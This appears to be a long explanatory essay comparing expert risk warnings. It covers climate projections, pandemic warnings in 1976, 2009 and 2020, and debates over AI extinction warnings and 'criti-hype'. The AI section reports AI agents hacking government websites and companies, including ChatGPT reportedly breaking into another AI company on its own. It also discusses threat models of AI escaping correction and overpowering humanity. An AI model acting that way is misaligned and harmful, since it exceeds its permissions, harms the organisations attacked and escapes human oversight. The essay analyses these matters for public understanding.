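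Both sides can be right, because scientists can overuse an extreme assumption about emissions and still neglect extreme consequences. A study can use RCP8.5 but stop in 2050, before warming in that scenario reaches 3 °C. A study that continues to 2100 may cover only a single crop or coast, so it offers little evidence about what happens when harvests, trade and governments fail together.

The count by Jehn and colleagues has a possible explanation besides caution. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and aim for 1.5 °C, and they then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. Scientists who answer the questions governments ask will write a lot about low levels of warming, even if they aren't afraid of sounding dramatic.

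### What climate scientists expect

If scientists were hiding darker views about the most likely outcome, surveys should show it. When *Nature* surveyed IPCC authors in 2021, about six in ten of the 92 who answered expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. Of the 380 senior IPCC authors and editors who responded to the *Guardian* in 2024, 77% expected at least 2.5 °C. A 2024 study by Seth Wynes and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors and found a median expectation of 2.7 °C.

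These expectations are far above the Paris goals but close to published projections of warming under current policies. On average, then, scientists do not seem to expect much more warming than they publish. Fewer than half of the scientists contacted by *Nature* or the *Guardian* replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to respond. If so, the true gap between what scientists expect and what they publish would be even smaller.

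Shanklin's remark about best guesses therefore does not seem to hold for global temperature today, though it may have held for other quantities or earlier reports. Harris's complaint about the more extreme possibilities is better supported. The clearest underestimates involve polar ice, which scientists understood poorly, and the extremes of the range, where a panel's members are least likely to agree. Individual scientists have been much less restrained, as the forecasts of an ice-free Arctic show.

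The surveys mostly asked scientists what they expect, so the answers are central estimates. Testing the thesis where it is strongest would require asking each member of a panel, privately and before drafting begins, how bad things could get with a probability of 5%, then comparing the answers with the published range.

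## Pandemic warnings in 1976, 2009 and 2020

Pandemic warnings can usually be checked within months, while climate projections take decades to check. In 1976 American health officials prepared for a flu pandemic that never came. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a flu pandemic that was milder than many governments had feared. In early 2020 several health authorities played down a virus that went on to kill millions of people.

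### The swine flu program of 1976

In January 1976 influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one soldier died after going on a night hike while ill. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu, a type that scientists linked to the pandemic of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Blood tests suggested it had infected 200 to 500 recruits, but investigators found no evidence that it had spread outside the camp.

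In 1976, the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu before the next winter. After the program collapsed, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Harvard professors Neustadt and Fineberg to work out how officials had reached that decision. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), draws on official files and interviews, which give unusually direct evidence of what the experts privately believed.

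The CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10. Most of them later said they had put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, although Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, thought one very likely. Nobody argued for a specific probability at the meeting. The advisers gave these figures after the pandemic did not appear, so hindsight may have lowered them.

The wording grew stronger as the warning moved up through the government:

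| Date (1976) | Speaker | How likely or serious |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | 2–20% |
| March 13 | David Sencer, CDC director, in a memo | "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| March 15 | David Mathews, health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| March 24 | President Gerald Ford, to the press | "a very real possibility" of an epidemic; "no one knows exactly how serious" |
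| April | Theodore Cooper, assistant health secretary, to Congress | "a strong possibility" and "a good likelihood" |

Mathews overstated the risk by far the most, but in a private note. Ford's wording fairly described a 20% chance, but not a 2% chance. Cooper reminded Congress that a related virus had killed half a million Americans in 1918, but did not add that few experts expected this one to be as severe.

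For 1918 to repeat, the virus had to spread and also be unusually deadly. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have had a separate small probability in mind for each condition. If both were 2%, the chance of a repeat was 0.04%, and multiplying Mathews's million deaths by that chance gives an average of 400. If both were 20%, the chance was 4% and the average was 40,000. Figures like these could justify buying vaccine under the cost-loss rule, but Congress and the public never saw them.

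Sencer later disputed where the exaggeration had started. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) wrote that the CDC had deliberately underemphasized the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff had brought it up in a memo to the White House. However, the second "fact" in Sencer's own memo was that the 1918 pandemic had killed 450,000 people in the United States. The CDC had also mentioned 1918 at a press conference in February.

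The experts had several reasons to keep their doubts to themselves. Kilbourne and others saw a chance to show the country the value of preventive medicine, and a colleague warned Sencer what people would say if a pandemic came and the CDC had left the vaccine in the refrigerator. When Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected, nobody spoke, though one later regretted not telling him to wait for proof of a real threat. CDC scientists told CBS anonymously that the program was unjustified. Climate scientists fear predicting too much, according to Brysse and colleagues, but these health officials mostly feared doing too little, because the deaths would have come quickly and people would have known whom to blame.

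One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared again. Sencer's staff had already rejected this because vaccination takes about two weeks to protect people, and air travelers could spread the flu across the country in that time. Their objection was reasonable, but Sencer never had the advisers debate what evidence should trigger the vaccinations.

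The program began on October 1 and vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in eleven weeks. By December doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralyzing nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. The estimated risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Officials stopped the program on December 16. The only new human case of swine flu that autumn without a direct link to pigs was in Concordia, Missouri.

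Sencer and Millar argued that the benefits would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had spread, and that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. But they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserved "serious question and debate".

### The World Health Organization's declaration in 2009

When another swine flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, officials remembered 1976. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) raised the question of whether the government would repeat its mistakes. According to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, European researchers watched closely for Guillain-Barré cases during the new vaccinations because of what had happened in 1976.

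More recently, planners had also come to fear H5N1, a bird flu virus that reemerged in people in 2003 and killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) describes how H5N1 transformed the scale of American preparations. Governments therefore responded to a fairly mild virus with plans they had drawn up for a much deadlier one.

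The WHO declared a pandemic on June 11, 2009, after counting 28,774 cases and 144 deaths across 74 countries. It stressed that its highest alert level described how far the virus had spread, not how severe it was. UN News (2009) reported that the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said "the overwhelming majority of patients experience mild symptoms". She expected the pandemic to be moderately severe, at least at first.

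A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national parliamentarians, accused the WHO of having "vastly overrated" the danger. Its rapporteur, the British politician Paul Flynn (2010), complained in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* of wasted money, unjustified fear and secrecy about the advisers' links with drug companies. According to PharmTech, he called the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was".

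Flynn also reported that some experts thought the WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had dropped severity from its criteria that May. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, made a similar complaint but blamed rigid pandemic plans, not a conspiracy with vaccine makers, according to Inside Story. Dropping severity mattered because several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so Chan could set off purchases meant for a severe illness while describing this one as mild.

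In 2011, an independent committee reviewed the WHO's performance. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the study of the 1976 program. According to a summary by the ECDC, the European disease agency, the committee concluded that the WHO had not exaggerated the severity of the pandemic. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticized the lack of a "consistent, measurable and understandable depiction of severity". The WHO had appointed the committee, which is a reason for some caution, but Chan's statements in June 2009 support its main conclusion.

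Later research also raised the estimated death toll. Flynn cited 17,919 deaths by April 2010, but this counted only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and most people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400), almost sixteen times the confirmed count. That total is no higher than in many ordinary flu seasons, when the WHO estimates 290,000 to 650,000 deaths, but most of the victims in 2009 were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mainly kills older people.

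This makes "a pandemic that never really was" an understatement and "moderate" fairly accurate. Flynn's own report noted that reliable estimates would take a year or two, but the Assembly reached its conclusion within months.

The charge of exaggeration fits some national governments better. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, published planning figures that ranged from 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths. Newspapers led with the 65,000, which Donaldson had presented as a worst case and not a forecast. But the official count was 457, so the whole range overstated the risk, even allowing for some deaths that officials missed.

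### What health authorities said in early 2020

Flynn had warned that lost trust could prove disastrous if the next pandemic was more severe. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, its highest formal alarm, on January 30, 2020, but it was slower to call the outbreak a pandemic. On February 24 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declined to use the word, saying that it did not yet fit the facts and might cause fear. He first used it on March 11. Because the WHO had already declared an emergency, this delay does not show that criticism over 2009 had made it more hesitant to warn the public.

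The WHO's earlier statements are harder to defend. On January 14 it wrote on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". The same day, one of its epidemiologists, Maria Van Kerkhove, told reporters that limited transmission between people was possible. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings from that month, in which Van Kerkhove and other WHO officials complained that China was giving them too little information to assess the danger. The tweet reported the Chinese findings accurately, but it left out how little the WHO trusted the data behind them, and so understated the risk relative to what some WHO staff believed.

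In Britain, minutes show a disagreement among scientists that the public did not hear about at the time. On February 21 an expert committee on respiratory viruses kept its assessment of the risk to the British population at "moderate". John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on the committee, wrote afterward that it should be high, because the virus was already spreading in several countries outside China. The other members seem to have sincerely read the same evidence less pessimistically, but Edmunds turned out to be right.

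American scientists gave the public conflicting messages. On February 25, 2020, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC said that the only question was when COVID-19 would spread in the United States, and that it might severely disrupt daily life. Three days later Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, and two colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the consequences might ultimately resemble those of a severe flu season. About 2% of confirmed patients in China had died, but they reasoned that many mild cases had gone uncounted. They were right about the uncounted cases but still understated the danger, since COVID-19 proved several times deadlier than seasonal flu.

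President Donald Trump showed the clearest gap between private belief and public statement. On February 7 he told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu. On March 9 he publicly compared it with ordinary flu, noting that flu did not shut down the country. Ten days later he told Woodward that he liked "playing it down" to avoid a panic. Unlike Fauci, whose comparison with flu was a mistaken scientific judgment, Trump contradicted what he had said he believed.

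### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published its ninth report on the virus, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020). The team calculated that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

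Ferguson and colleagues projected these figures for a scenario they did not expect, "the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The figures left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

The Imperial team assumed that each infected person initially infects 2.4 others. In a basic epidemic model, the share of the population that eventually catches the virus, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the initial number of people each case infects. With R = 2.4, z is about 88%. Imperial's more detailed model gave 81%, or about 53 million people in Great Britain, so its projection of 510,000 deaths implies that just under 1% of those infected would die. That closely matched the rate of about 0.9% estimated from an antibody survey Imperial ran in England in the summer of 2020.

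The report also covered several possible responses. "Mitigation" would slow the epidemic without stopping it, while "suppression" would bring cases down and keep them low. In the suppression scenarios below, distancing returned whenever 300 new patients a week needed intensive care.

| Scenario for Great Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating the sick, quarantining their households, distancing for people over 70 | About 255,000 |
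| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 94,000 |
| Suppression with school and university closures as well | 34,000 |

By the spring of 2022, about 190,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, which is between the projections for mitigation and suppression. This is an imperfect test of either projection, because Britain did not follow any of these policies consistently, more infectious variants emerged, and vaccines became available at the end of 2020. About a million Americans had died by spring 2022, less than half of the projected 2.2 million.

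Many people repeated the largest numbers without the condition. The trade magazine Healthcare Purchasing News presented the report as a prediction that the virus would kill 2.2 million Americans, although the passage it reprinted included the words "in an unmitigated epidemic". On March 29 Trump used the same figure as a benchmark, saying 100,000 to 200,000 deaths would mean his government had done a very good job.

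Omitting the condition also made the scientists look inconsistent. On March 25, two days after Britain's lockdown began, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000. His earlier forecast of 500,000 assumed no response, while the new figure assumed a strict one, but some commentators announced that he had retracted the forecast. Although Ferguson was the scientist best known for alarming the public, his estimate of 20,000 was too optimistic. It deserved more criticism than it got, because at least twice that many people had died by the end of June.

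Imperial scientists themselves later blurred the condition that people would carry on as normal. In June, another team at the university estimated that measures such as closing businesses and telling people to stay at home had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by May 4. One of the researchers told the BBC that "lockdown averted millions of deaths" across Europe, according to Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). But Report 9 had called it unlikely that people would carry on as normal during an unchecked epidemic. Many would have stayed at home without an order, so crediting government measures with all the averted deaths overstates their effect.

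### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

In its November 2025 report on political decisions during the pandemic, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) concluded that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. Its chair, Heather Hallett, a former judge, summed up the response as "too little, too late". The governments had relied partly on "misleading assurances" that the country was properly prepared, according to The Independent's *UK's pandemic response 'too little, too late', says inquiry chair* (2025).

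The inquiry's findings mostly support the scientists against the ministers. The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reported that the government had received "clear advice" that up to 80% of the population would be infected in a worst-case scenario. However, calling this a worst case may have weakened the warning by making it sound like an unlikely extreme. In Report 9, infection of about 80% of the population was the expected result if nobody did anything. Ministers who remembered Donaldson's figure of 65,000 also had a recent example of a worst case that came nowhere near happening.

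Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two epidemiologists who opposed lockdowns, think the inquiry was too easy on the advisers. In *The TTE Statement on the Inquiry's report* (2025), they object that the inquiry never explored why scientists had accepted mistaken assumptions about people spreading the virus without symptoms, or about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that the public would soon tire of restrictions. This criticism is fair, whatever one thinks of lockdowns, because both assumptions bear on the delay in Britain, and blaming ministers alone would hide the part scientific advice played in it.

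The inquiry attributed about 23,000 deaths in the first wave to the delay in locking down, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025). Like the 510,000, that number comes from a model of something that did not happen, so it needs to be read with care. It depends on how much people would have changed their behavior if the order had come earlier, when far fewer had seen anyone fall ill.

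## AI extinction warnings and the charge of "criti-hype"

Researchers who warn that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity have no earlier case to point to, whereas health officials in 1976 could compare a new influenza virus with those that had caused past pandemics. Critics say these warnings make AI sound more powerful than it is and therefore help the companies that sell it. Some call this "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech.

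### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The first famous warning after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and raised the gravest danger in the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no company paused.

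Two months later, hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

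The sentence contains no probability. Under the cost-loss rule, people can prioritize a danger even if they think it is unlikely. The press release's headline went further, placing the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers could easily take this to mean that extinction from AI is as likely as nuclear war, which the signatories had not claimed.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares presented the book at Harvard the following March, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The title is a conditional prediction that leaves no doubt about the result. Nobody has strong enough evidence to be certain about a machine that hasn't been built, so the title overstates the risk relative to the evidence, although Yudkowsky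 and Soares appear to believe it.

The Future of Life Institute also published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025, which now has 134,015 signatures. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In March 2026, trade unions and religious groups joined AI safety campaigners in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

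In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI then gave warnings too. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

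### What Vinsel meant by criti-hype

Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay he posted in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. He was writing about academics and journalists who criticized the technology industry, not about extinction. He complained that they often accepted the industry's claims about its products and merely called the results terrible instead of wonderful. One of his examples was Shoshana Zuboff, whose book on "surveillance capitalism" credits internet companies with great power over people's behavior. If targeted advertising works less well than the companies tell their customers, a critic who warns of mind control gives them free publicity.

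UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay from a German design school, applied the term "criti-hype" to the pause letter and to the journalists who repeated its claims. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They urged regulators to ignore "imaginary scenarios" and deal with wrongful arrests, discrimination, wage theft and deepfake pornography. The pause letter's footnotes cite a paper Bender co-wrote about the dangers of language models, and she and her co-authors objected that they had warned of a few people holding too much power, never of AI becoming too powerful.

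Vinsel's term "criti-hype" fits some of the warnings better than others. He was describing outsiders who believe a company's boasts, but Altman runs OpenAI, so if he exaggerates what its product can do, that is ordinary hype. Vice blurred this difference when it introduced Vinsel's essay by describing technological doom as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

The charge that extinction warnings are "criti-hype" combines the claims that they exaggerate AI's abilities, help AI companies, distract people from present harms and lack evidence. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

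### How well the skeptics judged AI's abilities

In 2023 Hanna and Bender wrote that language models could not reason, and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random. They also objected to OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, because outsiders could not test the claim without access to the data.

Their complaint about evidence was fair. The pause letter said that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and cited two papers in support, one from OpenAI and the other from Microsoft, OpenAI's main financial backer. The letter therefore relied on promoters' claims about their own product, much as Vinsel had described.

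But the skeptics' judgment of the technology has held up poorly. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest uses new problems every year, so the models could not simply have memorized the answers.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, have since hacked government websites and companies. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. A system that can break into computers is dangerous even if Bender is right that a model does not understand text as a person does. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became the subject of hype, still repeated the claim, out of date by the time the study appeared,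 that language models have trouble with logic because nobody designed them for it.

Stronger abilities alone don't prove that AI poses a risk of extinction. An essayist in Undark saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. The hacking incidents show part of such a path, but an agent that breaks into one company has overcome only that company's defenses.

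Suppose AI would cause extinction only if it became capable of overpowering humanity, pursued goals that conflict with human survival, escaped correction until too late, and then killed everyone rather than just many people. If each of these four conditions has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are met, the total risk is about 6%. Learning that AI will certainly become capable enough doubles the risk to 12.5%, but most of the uncertainty remains because the other three conditions concern the AI's goals and people's responses. A skeptic who was wrong about AI's abilities could still be right about those.

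### Who gains from the warnings

Dylan Baker, an engineer at Hanna's institute, called the May 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. On this view, a product that could end the world must be impressive, so the warning attracts customers and investors. The Undark essayist adds that warning of a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the harm its products already cause. *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", as quoted in Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

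Other critics suspect that AI companies want regulation that suits them. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful AI models. A large company can pay for the lawyers and safety tests that a license requires, but a start-up may not be able to. Licensing could therefore protect the leading companies from competition, an example of what economists call regulatory capture.

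One of these arguments implies that the warnings will prevent regulation, and the other implies that they will produce it. A California bill, SB 1047, provides a partial test. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made developers of advanced models legally liable. According to Bareis, big technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The warnings had helped produce a serious proposal for regulation. Large companies might still welcome milder rules that burden their smaller rivals more.

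Companies can also profit from dismissing the danger. Meta's leaders did not sign the May 2023 statement, and at the time the company was giving away models that strict licensing might have restricted.

Many of the signatories had no obvious reason to help OpenAI sell chatbots. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, are university professors. Hinton had just left Google, and another signatory was a former president of Estonia. Such people may still want attention or research grants, and Bareis points out that the same few donors fund many of the organizations involved. But even the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who dismissed the statement as bluffing, told Popular Science that most of the signatories "mean well."

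The warnings have also created legal trouble for the companies. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, arguing that the companies endanger the public and so violate California's unfair competition law.

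The plaintiffs use the executives' own words against them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Amodei's 2025 estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", an outcome that need not mean extinction.

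Altman's remark continued, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created." The whole remark sounds more like a joke than an estimate. The plaintiffs quote it, and someone who thinks the warnings are marketing could quote it just as easily. But Altman made it before OpenAI existed, so he was not trying to sell ChatGPT.

Florida had already gone to court in September 2026, when its attorney general sought to stop OpenAI from developing what the state called a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without safeguards approved by outsiders, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after this filing. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes another suit from that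 month, which accuses the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development.

These consequences came three years after the May 2023 statement, so they aren't evidence of what the executives hoped to gain by signing it. But they give company lawyers a reason to ask executives to say less. Public Citizen is using AI executives' statements as evidence, whereas the car manufacturers who challenged Hansen cited glaciologists' silence in court.

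Marketing may motivate some executives' warnings, especially about a model they are about to sell, but it does not explain why professors signed or why Coxon gave up his job.

### Whether extinction warnings distract the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about the harm AI does now. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describes three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

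Participants in the main treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

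The extinction headlines did make people take extinction more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
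|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses produces some false positives.

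Six of the seven changes were rises, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of the six was statistically significant. The one fall, of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in the larger third study, so it was probably due to chance. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

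The experiments measured opinions after a single reading, not after years of news coverage. Participants also did not have to give anything up to read about extinction, whereas a newspaper that prints one story about AI may leave out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the study does not settle whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hanna and Bender were mainly worried about regulators, so Hoes and Gilardi tested only part of their claim. Hoes herself cautiously said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich.

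The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract policymakers is mixed. Bareis argues that the open letters sidelined questions about misinformation and the power of a few companies. This complaint is reasonable for the one-sentence statement, which mentions neither. It is less fair to the pause letter, whose signatories asked for independent audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks for synthetic content. The House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, so it was clearly still paying attention to immediate harms. Public Citizen's lawsuit cites both cyberattacks that have already happened and the danger of extinction.

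Some of the distraction may come from the critics. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in a 2024 follow-up that academics who condemn the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped inventions instead of the technologies that are hurting people now.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most detailed argument that the warnings lack evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, even if the models improved quickly. Slow adoption would give people time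 to find and correct problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that an AI can be very intelligent and still do little damage if people limit its permissions, monitor it and secure their computers. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. They replied that nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important, because it would already have failed at smaller tasks by taking orders too literally.

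They called this kind of catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example was the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected their uncertainty about the asteroid's course, and better measurements soon ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement could show that countries with nuclear weapons will never use them.

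Narayanan and Kapoor still favored responding to speculative risks, with research to reduce the uncertainty and with defenses that would be useful however AI turns out. They opposed restricting advanced AI to a few companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

The writer Scott Alexander replied in July 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argued that people were adopting AI quickly, even in jobs where mistakes matter. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the decisive steps take place inside one AI company, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that happened, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would offer little protection.

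The hacking incidents of 2026 count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had expected developers to notice dangerous behavior while the stakes were still low. Instead, agents broke into real companies and government websites. However, people discovered these attacks, and ordinary security work can make future ones harder. The incidents are good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of an agent, but much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control permanently.

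By November 2025, the two sides agreed on a good deal. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*, they wrote that today's AI was a normal technology, but that AI able to do everything people can do would not be if it arrived soon. They also wrote that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that people should not let it control critical systems. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon such powerful AI will arrive and how much warning people will get.

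Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found a Cambridge research center on existential risk, objects to demanding strong evidence before taking a danger seriously. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", sums up the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Price argues that people must be extremely sure before dismissing the risk from AI, and that *Nature*'s editors had nothing like the expertise this requires.

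His argument is a reply to critics who think a lack of proof is reason enough to ignore the warnings. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI creates dangers of its own, a small chance of extinction does not automatically justify the restrictions.

### When a speaker's motive matters

A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false, so the danger from AI could be real even if Altman mentions it to impress investors.

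A speaker's motive affects how much a listener can learn from a warning. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. If an executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides no information, and the listener should stay at 5% rather than drop to zero. But an independent researcher might be 80% likely to give the warning if the danger were real and 20% likely if it were not. Hearing it from that researcher should raise the listener's estimate to about 17%.

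Bareis compares the people who drive hype to those the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. If an executive fits that description, the executive's warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. But Bareis's list of prominent people commenting on chatbots includes Hinton and Bengio as well as Altman and Musk, and there is little reason to doubt that Hinton and Bengio believe their own warnings.

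Motive matters less when listeners can check the reasoning. Anyone can read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, or Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and look for a weak step. Motive matters more when an executive describes unpublished tests, because the executive is asking people to trust both the results and the choice of which ones to mention. It also matters when a warning comes with proposed rules, since an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still favor the rules that would hurt competitors most.

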